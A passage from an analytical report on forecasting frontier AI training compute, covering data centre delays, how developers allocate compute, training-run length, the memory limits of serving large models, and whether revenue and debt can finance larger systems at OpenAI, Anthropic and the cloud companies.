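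Only Relae gives a figure for comparison, seven cancellations in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects through formal denials or zoning bans. Such decisions usually come before construction, so they mainly threaten capacity planned for 2028 and later.

Political opposition may reduce that later capacity further. In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed curbs on data centre construction, and voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). The energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk after the elections, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Four of the seven Stargate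 sites are in Texas or Ohio. OpenAI responded by promising to publish its construction plans and annual progress updates, which would help outsiders check its dates.

Even the largest companies depend on other firms to finish data centres on time. In *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, Martucci (2026) reports that shortages of skilled workers and equipment are threatening projects backed by big technology companies. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its expected capital expenditure for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries".

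The cut is only 3% of Microsoft's budget, but the amount of computing it represents depends on what was delivered late. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, which includes chips, $5 billion would pay for about 130 megawatts. If only buildings were late, at $12 billion per gigawatt, the same sum would pay for about 420 megawatts, and there might be no buildings to house another $11 billion worth of chips. Microsoft could not easily have rented space elsewhere, because only 1.4% of data centre capacity in the main markets was vacant in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*).

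### Why requests for power overstate what companies will build

A developer that needs one site may apply for power at several and build wherever it gets permits and electricity first. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* calls the resulting requests "phantom" load, because the data centres may never be built. In Texas, requests for grid connections total more than five times the state's existing electricity supply, according to EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026).

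Grid operators' figures can be too high even for a site that is under construction. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, planned for 1,480 megawatts of Microsoft load in 2026 at Mount Pleasant, where Fairwater is. By that summer, Fairwater had 369 megawatts of IT power, or about 440 megawatts with a typical allowance for cooling, which is 30% of the planned load. The second building would bring it to 60%, but Epoch AI doesn't expect that until 2027. Data centres also rarely draw all the power they can. Epoch AI finds that their average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

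Several firms have estimated how much of the announced capacity companies will build. The estimate in the EconoTimes headline, based on thousands of planned facilities in the United States, is 35%. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that only 25% of the power planned for more than 350 projects, each over 100 megawatts, will come into use. It assumes that half the projects go ahead and half of those reach their planned capacity. Multiplying the two halves gives 25%, but this leaves out the power supplied by sites that are built smaller than planned, so the true share should be higher if the assumptions are right.

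Applying these percentages to the 190 gigawatts that Patrizio says developers have announced since 2024 would leave roughly 50 to 65 gigawatts. The percentages can't be applied to the sites in Epoch AI's database, which are already under construction.

### When the same dollars buy less computing

Rising prices can reduce future capacity even if every site opens on time. Epoch AI allows $38 billion for each gigawatt, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and power equipment. Alphabet's spending was split similarly in the third quarter of 2026, when 65% of its technical infrastructure investment went to servers and networking.

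If the computing equipment cost 30% more, a gigawatt would cost $45.8 billion, and a fixed budget would buy 17% less computing. A price rise in only one component has a smaller effect. Suppose memory accounts for a fifth of the equipment's cost and its price doubles. A gigawatt would then cost $43.2 billion, and the same budget would buy 12% less computing.

A 30% rise in equipment prices raises the all-in cost of a gigawatt by only about 20%. At the usual 1.4-fold annual improvement in price-performance, that 20% would cancel six to seven months of progress. A price rise would also make spending growth overstate capacity growth. The four largest hyperscalers spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If the cost of a gigawatt had risen by 20% over that year, their spending would have bought only about 53% more capacity.

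Forecasts that start from power avoid this problem, because a site with a fixed electricity supply can run the same number of chips whatever they cost, as long as its owner can still afford them. But Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every site and date, so its cost estimates would not show a price rise. A forecaster could look for a rise by comparing companies' reported spending with the megawatts they bring online. If spending per megawatt increases, equipment has probably become more expensive or companies are paying further in advance for future sites.

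### How much delay to allow for

The delays in the table of sites were longer for forecasts that looked further ahead. Counting from the date of the forecast, Fairwater's first building and the full Abilene site each took about a quarter longer than forecast. All of Fairwater is now expected to take over a third longer, and Hyperion's first phase over two-fifths longer. Four cases are too few for a precise rule, and two of the opening dates are still in the future.

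In November 2025, Epoch AI also forecast when five sites would reach 1 gigawatt of facility power, with dates from January to July 2026. By the end of November 2026, three had reached it: Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, Abilene. Meta's Prometheus, due in May, had 676 megawatts of IT power, or about 810 megawatts including a typical allowance for cooling. Microsoft's site at Fayetteville in Georgia, a borderline case due in March, had about 760 megawatts. Some of the shortfall may come from changes in Epoch AI's estimates of the sites' size.

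Industry-wide data suggest that most projects nearing completion open roughly on time. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late. The energy intelligence firm Currence expected delays to 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026. Latitude Media attributes a similar forecast to Sightline, another research firm, but both forecasts cover 777 projects, so they are probably one piece of evidence.

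More than 50% of the capacity due in 2026 may open late. Patrizio reports that only 5 of the 16 gigawatts due that year were visibly under construction, and that large data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Unless construction had begun unnoticed, the other 11 gigawatts (69%) could not have opened by the end of the year.

A reasonable allowance therefore depends on how far a site has progressed:

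| State of the site | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Cooling installed, power connected | 1–3 months |
| Under construction, due in one to two years | 4–8 months |
| Due later, or waiting for a new power plant | About a year, or until the plant is due if that is later |
| Announced, with no construction | A 25–50% chance that it opens at all |

These judgements are based on a small number of sites, and builders sometimes finish much sooner, as xAI did with Colossus 1. If training compute is growing fivefold a year, a six-month delay would make the largest training run on a given date less than half as large as it would otherwise have been.

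Delays slow growth only if they are getting longer. If every site opens six months late, training compute reaches each level six months later but grows at the same rate. If the typical delay lengthened from four months to 11 over two years, capacity that would have grown fourfold a year would grow only about 2.9-fold. The largest sites show no sign of such a slowdown yet. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

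## How much of the capacity goes into one training run

A developer can double its data centre capacity without training a larger model, because it also uses its chips to serve users, run experiments, produce training data and train smaller models. Forecasts based on capacity therefore need a figure for the share that goes into one training run, and developers rarely publish that share.

### How developers divide their compute

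The most detailed breakdown is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. It relies on documents OpenAI shared with investors that September, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was one year's share of a research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research spending in 2024. It could not tell how OpenAI separates research from training, so it combined them as $5 billion of research and development (R&D). It then estimated the cost of the final training run for each released model, excluding preparatory trial runs.

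| Use of compute, OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, basic research, unreleased models | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Final run of GPT-4.5 | about $0.4 billion | 6% |
| Final runs of all other released models | about $0.1 billion | 1% |

The GPT-4.5 figure uses the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, about 63,000 H100s for four months at a little over $2 an hour each. The last row includes GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo and the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's first reasoning models. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts at a task. All these numbers are rough, partly because the documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years, R&D would come to $6 billion and the share for final runs would be even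 smaller.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for the leaders, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends on an uncertain estimate for its video models, and falls to about 12% without them.

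A training run can account for a small share of a developer's annual spending and still use a large share of its chips while it lasts. GPT-4.5 probably trained from May to September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 385,000 a year later, so OpenAI probably had around 200,000 halfway through the run. GPT-4.5's 40,000 to 100,000 chips would have been 20 to 50% of that fleet. A forecaster who starts from capacity needs this share of chips, and would underestimate the run's compute several times over by using the 6% share of annual spending instead.

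Serving users took a larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI concludes from press reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Audited accounts described in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* suggest that R&D took more than half. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft totalled $17.2 billion, of which $10.6 billion (62%) was for R&D and $6.0 billion (35%) was for cost of revenue, the accounting category for delivering what customers pay for. That total is more than the $16.3 billion that press reports gave for OpenAI's entire cloud bill, so the two sources probably don't measure quite the same thing. On these figures, R&D's share was between about 50 and 62%, down from 74% in 2024.

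The research firm Sacra projects that OpenAI's inference costs will rise from $8.4 billion in 2025 to $14.1 billion in 2026, which looks low. That would be only 28% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute, leaving far more for training. But OpenAI spent about 64 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue in 2025, and its annualised revenue reached $40 billion in July 2026. At the same ratio, inference would cost about $26 billion a year, or half the compute budget. OpenAI could spend less if its models have become cheaper to run, but growing demand pushes spending up. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned that a "compute crunch" was probably near, because demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to serve them.

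Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total expenses that Epoch AI puts at about $9.7 billion. If its cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's, as reported, training took about 60% of that bill. The figures from Anthropic's share sale are less helpful because they combine compute and infrastructure into a single expense, which Sacra notes covers more than serving customers.

In theory, developers should split their compute spending fairly evenly between training and inference. They can often get the same performance by using more compute for training and less for each answer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from the case where a tenfold increase in training compute cuts inference compute tenfold. Total cost is then lowest when the developer spends equally on both, because another dollar of training saves one dollar of inference.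 If training were twice as effective at saving inference, the developer should spend twice as much on training as on inference. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost only about a quarter as much as its inference, so its spending fits the theory better if experiments count as training costs.

The amount of reinforcement learning also matters because reinforcement learning, like other post-training, uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35% for pre-training on the chips that MiniMax and Z.ai used. A training system that spent half its time on pre-training at 40% utilisation and half on reinforcement learning at 10% would do 38% fewer operations than a forecaster would calculate by assuming 40% throughout.

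### How long a run can usefully last

A developer can also enlarge a run by giving it more time, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are a poor use of chips. Suppose a company wants to release a model on a particular date. If it starts early, it has longer to train, but it commits to the algorithms and chips available at the start. If it waits, it has less time but better methods and hardware. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year. What a run achieves is then proportional to its length, L, multiplied by (3 × 1.35)^−L, with L in years. This is greatest when

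L = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The best length for a training run is between 6.1 and 14.2 months, allowing for uncertainty in the growth rates. It depends most on the pace of algorithmic progress, falling from about 12 months if progress is twofold a year to less than six months if it is sixfold. If AI systems speed up research on algorithms, as some forecasters expect, long runs will become less worthwhile.

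Epoch AI estimated when developers would reach the limit by fitting a trend to the training times of 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest when it came out. Training time grew 1.4-fold a year, and at that rate it would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027. The 90% interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029, so the trend may already have ended.

Epoch AI assumed that growing budgets give developers no extra reason to delay starting a run, since with some engineering effort they can add new chips to a run in progress. Improving algorithms may not give them a reason to delay either, because they can train an existing model further with newer methods. The total time spent training one model could therefore exceed nine months.

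### Spreading a run over several sites

Once runs stop getting longer, developers can only make them larger by using more or faster chips. They may eventually need more chips than a single site can power. Nesov estimates that the largest run of 2028 will use 3 gigawatts, while Stargate's Shackelford County site is due to have about 2 gigawatts late that year.

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis suggests that distance need not prevent a developer from spreading one run across several sites, since the network links Epoch expected by 2030 would support runs of at least 3e29 FLOP. But in pre-training, the sites have to combine their results after each batch, so a fault or slow connection at one can hold up all the others. The developer also has to free chips at several sites for the same months.

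Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute across sites than pre-training. Each site can generate and grade attempts on its own, and mainly needs to receive updated weights and send back the results. A developer with many sites but weak connections between them might therefore put its new capacity into reinforcement learning before it attempts a larger pre-training run.

### The cost of serving a very large model

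A developer that could train a very large model may still choose not to, because the model would be slow or expensive to use. To generate each token, chips have to read the model's weights from memory. The chips in a closely connected group, such as an NVL72 rack, can read their shares of the weights in parallel. If the model is too big for one rack, the work has to pass through several racks in turn, and each adds a delay.

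Nesov calculated how large a model could be and still produce 80 tokens a second for each user, if each pass through the model yields three tokens. Each pass can then take at most 37.5 milliseconds. A GB200 rack takes 24 milliseconds to read all its memory. If weights fill half of the memory, each rack adds 12 milliseconds to a pass, and reading the stored text of users' conversations adds another 12 in total. Two racks therefore need 36 milliseconds, which is within the limit, while three need 48, which is too slow. With 14 terabytes of memory per rack and four bits per weight, two racks can hold a model of about 27 trillion weights in half their memory.

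The same reasoning gives a limit of only 1.3 trillion weights for the H100 servers of 2023. Nesov estimates that a model with 4.2 trillion weights would have made the best use of the compute available for models in 2024, and that GPT-4.5 has roughly 7 trillion. If that is right, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 before it had hardware that could serve it quickly and cheaply.

Good engineering may get around this limit. A commenter on Nesov's argument pointed out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek served its V3 model on groups of 320 chips spread across 40 separate servers. Nesov doubts that this approach would work for the largest models.

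Nesov expects memory to matter less from now on. The largest models of 2028 would have about 240 trillion weights, and Nvidia's Rubin Ultra racks could serve models with up to 442 trillion. If those racks arrived late, developers would have to use the previous design, which is limited to 83 trillion. Nesov also estimates that the 2028 model would cost 3.3 times as much to run per input token as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which suggests a price of $33 per million input tokens instead of $10. If few customers would pay that, the developer could earn more from a smaller model.

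### Nesov's estimates for 2026 to 2031

In the 2026 estimates, Nesov multiplies a leading developer's total power capacity by the share it uses for pre-training and by the computing that each gigawatt provides. Nesov assumes three months of pre-training with 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

| Year of model | Total capacity at end of previous year | Capacity used for pre-training | Chips | Training compute |
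|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1–2 gigawatts | 0.3 gigawatts | H100 or Trainium 2 | 1.3e27 FLOP |
| 2027 | 3–4 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt | Blackwell | 6e27 FLOP |
| 2028 | 10 gigawatts | 3 gigawatts | Blackwell | 2e28 FLOP |
| 2029 | 17 gigawatts | 5 gigawatts | Rubin | 8e28 FLOP |
| 2030 | 28 gigawatts | 7 gigawatts | Rubin | 1e29 FLOP |
| 2031 | 40 gigawatts | 11 gigawatts | Feynman | 2.2e29 FLOP |

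For 2026, 200,000 H100s at 2e15 operations per second each have a combined peak speed of 4e20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation for three months (7.9e6 seconds), they perform 1.3e27 FLOP. For 2028, 3 gigawatts would power about 1.25 million Blackwell chips at 5e15 operations per second each, which would perform 2e28 FLOP at the same utilisation over the same period. For 2031, 11 gigawatts of Feynman chips, the generation after Rubin, would have a peak speed of about 7e22 operations per second and perform 2.2e29 FLOP. Nesov had to guess both the speed and the power use of Feynman chips.

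Training compute grows about 15-fold from 2026 to 2028, or almost fourfold a year. Most of this comes from a tenfold increase in power, and the remaining factor of 1.5 comes from more computing per watt. From 2028 to 2031, training compute grows 11-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. Power rises only 3.7-fold in those three years, so growth depends much more on better chips.

Nesov takes the figure of 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027 from claims about OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans, and derives the later capacity totals from a SemiAnalysis estimate of the world's AI compute. If construction delays left a developer with 7 gigawatts instead of 10, and the shares stayed the same, the 2028 run would fall to 1.4e28 FLOP.

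The share used for pre-training is even less certain. The assumed share from 2028 onwards is 25 to 30% of capacity, which fits the estimate of 20 to 50% for GPT-4.5, but that is a single case. The 0.3 gigawatts assumed for 2026 is only 16% of the capacity OpenAI reported for the end of 2025, and 21% of the capacity OpenAI's memo attributed to Anthropic. Some of the growth to 2028 therefore comes from assuming that developers will use a larger share of their chips for one run. At a constant 20%, the 2028 run would be 1.3e28 FLOP.

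A nine-month run on the same chips would triple every figure in the last column, raising the 2028 estimate to 6e28 FLOP. That is slightly above the 5e28 that Nesov had considered possible for 2028 in *Slowdown After 2028*.

The supply of text affects how models are designed and how much they gain from the compute, but not the compute totals. Nesov assumes that developers have up to 200 trillion tokens of unique training data, perhaps half of it text. The 2026 model uses an eighth of its weights for each token and learns most efficiently from about 120 tokens per active weight. At six operations per active weight per token, 1.3e27 FLOP is enough to train 1.3 trillion active weights on 160 trillion tokens, so the data suffice.

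By 2028 there would be too little data for an ideal run. Nesov expects models by then to use only a thirtieth of their weights for each token, which raises the ideal ratio of training tokens to active weights to 240. At that ratio, a 2e28 FLOP run would need 3.7 trillion active weights and 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the supply. Nesov splits the shortfall equally between model size and repeated data, so the developer would make the model 2.1 times larger than ideal and train it on the same data 2.1 times. In 2031 the ideal run would need 15 times the supply, and the developer would train on the same data almost four times.

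A model learns less from data it has already seen. Nesov guesses that the 2028 model's extra compute and sparser design would be equivalent to a 30-fold increase in compute if data were plentiful, but perhaps only 20-fold with the shortage. A developer that expected a poor return might use much less compute for the run than its chips could supply. But the estimate of 200 trillion tokens may be too low. One commenter suggested that developers could have far more data, including images, video and code collected from their users.

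### Why GPT-5 could use less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 came out about five months after GPT-4.5 and used less training compute. OpenAI could improve its models by scaling up reinforcement learning instead of pre-training because reinforcement learning was still a small part of training. Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's first reasoning models took between 1 and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model. If pre-training takes 3e25 FLOP and reinforcement learning a tenth of that, doing ten times as much reinforcement learning adds 2.7e25 FLOP, while ten times as much pre-training adds 2.7e26. Where the two improve the model by a similar amount, reinforcement learning therefore needs a tenth of the extra compute.

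A smaller model was also more practical because it generates attempts faster during reinforcement learning and OpenAI could serve it to hundreds of millions of people on the chips it already had.

Nesov thinks OpenAI probably built both o3, a reasoning model, and GPT-5.1, an update of GPT-5, on the pre-trained model behind GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP. Even if reinforcement learning had doubled that, GPT-5.1 would have used at most 1e26, a third of the central estimate for GPT-4.5. Nesov's own figure for GPT-4o is higher, about 2e26 with 8-bit arithmetic, but doubling it gives about 4e26, still less than the 6e26 Nesov estimates for models of GPT-4.5's size.

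This saving is hard to repeat. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, scaling it up another tenfold takes as much extra compute as scaling up pre-training tenfold, so total training compute has to rise again. Epoch AI expected this to happen by GPT-6.

The limited evidence on later models suggests that it has risen. Nesov estimates 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Mythos 5 and possibly GPT-5.5. The two Abilene buildings that were open before GPT-5.5's release could have done about 9e26 FLOP in 3.5 months, three times the estimate for GPT-4.5. But OpenAI has not published how many of the buildings' chips it used, or for how long.

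### What outsiders can no longer measure

Outsiders have had less information since early 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI acknowledged that it had limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models after that point. Without disclosures, outsiders often base one estimate on another. Nesov, for example, reasons that Mythos 5 probably used no more than four times as much pre-training compute as Anthropic's earlier Opus 4. Since the ideal number of weights grows with the square root of compute, Nesov concludes that Mythos 5 probably has at most twice as many active weights as Opus 4.6, a later model in the Opus series. Denain and Wu hoped that share sales by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide more data on compute spending.

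The remaining evidence fits two readings. The first is that the trend has continued and GPT-5 was a temporary exception. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, roughly matching the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute. If developers give a steady share of their chips to the largest run, that run has kept growing too.

In the second, training compute has fallen behind. If it had grown four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in July 2025, it would have reached 3.6e27 to 4.9e27 FLOP by December 2026. Nesov's estimate for the largest models of the year is only about a third of that. Developers may have used their new chips for serving customers, experiments and reinforcement learning instead of larger final runs.

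The gap between the readings is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. If the largest run of 2026 lasted nine months instead of three, Nesov's method would give 3.9e27 FLOP, which is on trend. Part of the gap may also come from definitions, because Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training together, while Nesov's figures cover only pre-training. If reinforcement learning now takes as much compute as pre-training, the total for the 2026 model would be 2.6e27 FLOP. Forecasters can therefore be fairly confident that capacity has kept growing rapidly, but they can't yet tell whether the largest run has grown as fast.

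This is a problem for governments as well as forecasters, because some AI rules apply to models above a threshold of training compute. Epoch AI projected that 10 notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Without disclosure, outsiders can only estimate which models those are. Measures of training compute also leave out the compute used when a model answers, and developers increasingly improve results by using more of it, according to GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*.

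## Whether revenue and borrowing can pay for the next round

Forecasts of continued growth and of a slowdown are fairly similar on chips and electricity up to 2028. After that, they differ mainly on money. In Nesov's 2025 calculation, a leading training system costs about $140 billion in 2028 and would cost $770 billion in 2030 if the trend continued. Epoch AI projects about $200 billion for 2030. What a developer could afford depends on its revenue and on how much investors will advance before that revenue arrives.

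### The revenue a larger system would need

A rough estimate takes three assumptions:

revenue needed per year = cost of the system ÷ years of useful life ÷ share of revenue spent on compute ÷ share of compute spending that pays for the system

Suppose a $140 billion system is useful for five years, so it costs $28 billion a year. If the developer spends the same amount on compute to serve customers, its compute spending totals $56 billion a year. If that is half of its revenue, the developer needs revenue of $112 billion a year.

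The five-year assumption is a little shorter than the six years over which Alphabet writes off its servers, according to Fitzgerald. Alphabet writes off its data centres over 7 to 40 years, but chips make up most of the cost and lose value quickly. If price-performance keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, the same computing speed will cost less than a fifth as much after five years. The other two assumptions are close to recent experience. Anthropic spent 57% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, and OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between customers and research in 2025.

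| Assumptions | $140 billion system | $200 billion system | $770 billion system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable: 6 years, 60% of revenue, 60% of compute | $65 billion | $93 billion | $360 billion |
| Middle: 5 years, 50%, 50% | $112 billion | $160 billion | $620 billion |
| Demanding: 4 years, 40%, 40% | $220 billion | $310 billion | $1.2 trillion |

These figures leave out interest and electricity. If the developer borrowed the whole cost at 9% and repaid it in equal instalments over five years, the revenue needed would rise by 29%, to $144 billion for the smallest system and about $790 billion for the largest. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add roughly another 10% of the original figure. But a developer can serve customers on the system between training runs, which lowers the revenue it needs.

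According to Stan, OpenAI projected in July that its revenue would rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. On the middle assumptions, revenue of $350 billion would support a system costing about $440 billion. That is more than twice Epoch AI's projection but well below $770 billion.

Investors' expectations for Anthropic are higher. PitchBook (2026) calculated that the company's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40 to 50%. Anthropic's share sale in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion. If the required revenue rises in proportion, Anthropic would have to earn $540–700 billion in 2030, about what the $770 billion system would need. This scaling is crude because part of the higher valuation is the cash that Anthropic raised. Share prices can also fall much faster than anyone can cancel a data centre.

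Timing is also a problem, because most orders for a 2030 system would be placed in 2028 and 2029. If OpenAI's revenue grew by the same factor every year to reach $350 billion, it would be only $112 billion in 2028. Lenders and shareholders would have to pay for the larger system based on revenue still two years away.

### What developers earn and what they pay for compute

Anthropic's results are the best evidence that revenue can keep up. The table takes revenue from the company's filings, as reported by Rijo, and compute costs from Forlini and from 吕's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026). The compute costs for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from the growth rate and nine-month total in 吕's article.

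| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.70 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.70 |

Within a year, Anthropic's revenue rose from less than the cost of its compute to nearly twice that cost. Much of the growth came from existing customers, who spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, slightly more than a $140 billion system requires under the favourable assumptions. One more quarter of growth at the latest rate would bring it to $100 billion a year, where Nesov thought a successful AI company's revenue might level off.

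Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed, however, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. The fall in revenue per dollar spent on compute is a more direct warning. Between the two quarters, revenue rose by only $1.27 for each extra dollar spent on compute.

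Part of the explanation is the price of compute. Anthropic says the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term capacity bought "significantly" less compute than it would have under multi-year contracts. If that capacity had cost a fifth less, revenue per dollar of compute would have been about $1.90. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Expensive short-term compute and the 30% rise in chip rental prices during 2026 are signs of strong demand, but they also make new models more expensive to train and serve.

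Anthropic could keep buying for some time even if growth slowed further. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that its share sales then brought in $119.5 billion. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders, and the rest brings the total to roughly $264 billion, or about 59% of what Anthropic has committed to pay by the end of 2030. It has spent little of its investors' money so far. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

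OpenAI is in a weaker position. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target. Revenue had grown by about 50% in the third quarter. Two months is too short a period to show a trend, particularly since the reports attribute the stall to one poorly received model. The revenue figure is also imprecise because OpenAI adds subscription income to a yearly projection of customers' usage, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

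OpenAI's projected revenue of $36 billion for 2026 would cover about 72% of the $50 billion it has committed to spend on compute that year. The company lost $13.5 billion from operations in the third quarter and now expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. A source told Fortune that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available to spend, it would last almost three years at the 2026 rate.

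OpenAI would need outside money to carry out its plan to 2030 even if sales recover. If its annual revenue grew at a steady rate from $36 billion to $350 billion, it would total about $760 billion over the five years, less than the $856 billion OpenAI plans to spend on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI projected a cash shortfall of $278 billion over the same period. Subtracting the $45 billion for 2026 and the $130 billion in hand leaves about $100 billion still to raise. Raising it looks harder than it did in the summer. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, lowered its proposed valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, and was still struggling to complete the round in December.

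Anthropic may have won some of the customers OpenAI was counting on, so OpenAI's difficulties are weak evidence about total demand for AI. One successful developer may be enough to pay for the largest training run.

### Free cash flow and debt at the cloud companies

Cloud companies, which buy most of the chips, also report strong demand. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%. Microsoft's chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply. Some of this revenue is the developers' own spending on compute, so cloud growth and developers' growth are not independent evidence.

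The evidence for a limit is in free cash flow, the cash a company has left from its operations after capital expenditure. For Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta combined, Fitzgerald gives these totals:

| Twelve months to | Combined free cash flow |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | $209 billion |
| June 2026 | $151 billion |
| September 2026 | $62 billion |

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A European fine and stocking up on TPU systems for sale caused part of Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall, but Amazon's shortfall reflects sustained spending. Amazon's free cash flow over twelve months was minus $42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier. If the four companies' combined free cash flow fell by as much again as it did in the latest period, it would be negative.

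These companies can no longer pay for rapid growth out of current earnings, though each could restore its cash flow by building less. Fitzgerald expects their capital expenditure to rise from about $730 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027, an increase of about $270 billion. If it does, they will have to borrow or draw on savings unless cash from operations rises by roughly $200 billion.

The five largest cloud companies issued $121 billion of debt in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years, according to a Bank of America figure cited in *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt* (Edwards, 2025). Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that AI-related bonds from hyperscalers will exceed $305 billion in 2026. That is more than twice the 2025 total and about 8% of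 all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. If issuance doubled again, the share would approach 16%, and buyers might well demand higher interest.

Interest rates have risen for reasons that include energy prices and worries about government debt. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that AI investment may also be pushing rates up by increasing the demand for capital. It describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others, though it has found little such spread so far.

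Shareholders can also limit spending. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its third-quarter results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. One reason was that growth in search revenue had slowed from 19% at the start of the year to 12%. Search advertising helps pay for Alphabet's data centres, so if search weakened, the company would depend more on AI revenue or on lenders.

### Circular financing in one example

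Financing is circular when a supplier provides the money that a customer uses to buy from it. For example, Broadcom leases TPUs to Anthropic and lets it cover up to $42 billion of the rent with notes, which are a debt to Broadcom, rather than cash. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the 9% interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. If Anthropic issued all $42 billion at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

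Broadcom itself has to raise money to supply chips on these terms. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was in talks with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to raise more than $60 billion of debt for AI chips for Anthropic and others. Broadcom was also one of seven suppliers that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. If the loan went through, outside lenders would pay for the chips, Broadcom would have a customer for them, and Anthropic could train on them well before revenue from its own customers had covered their cost.

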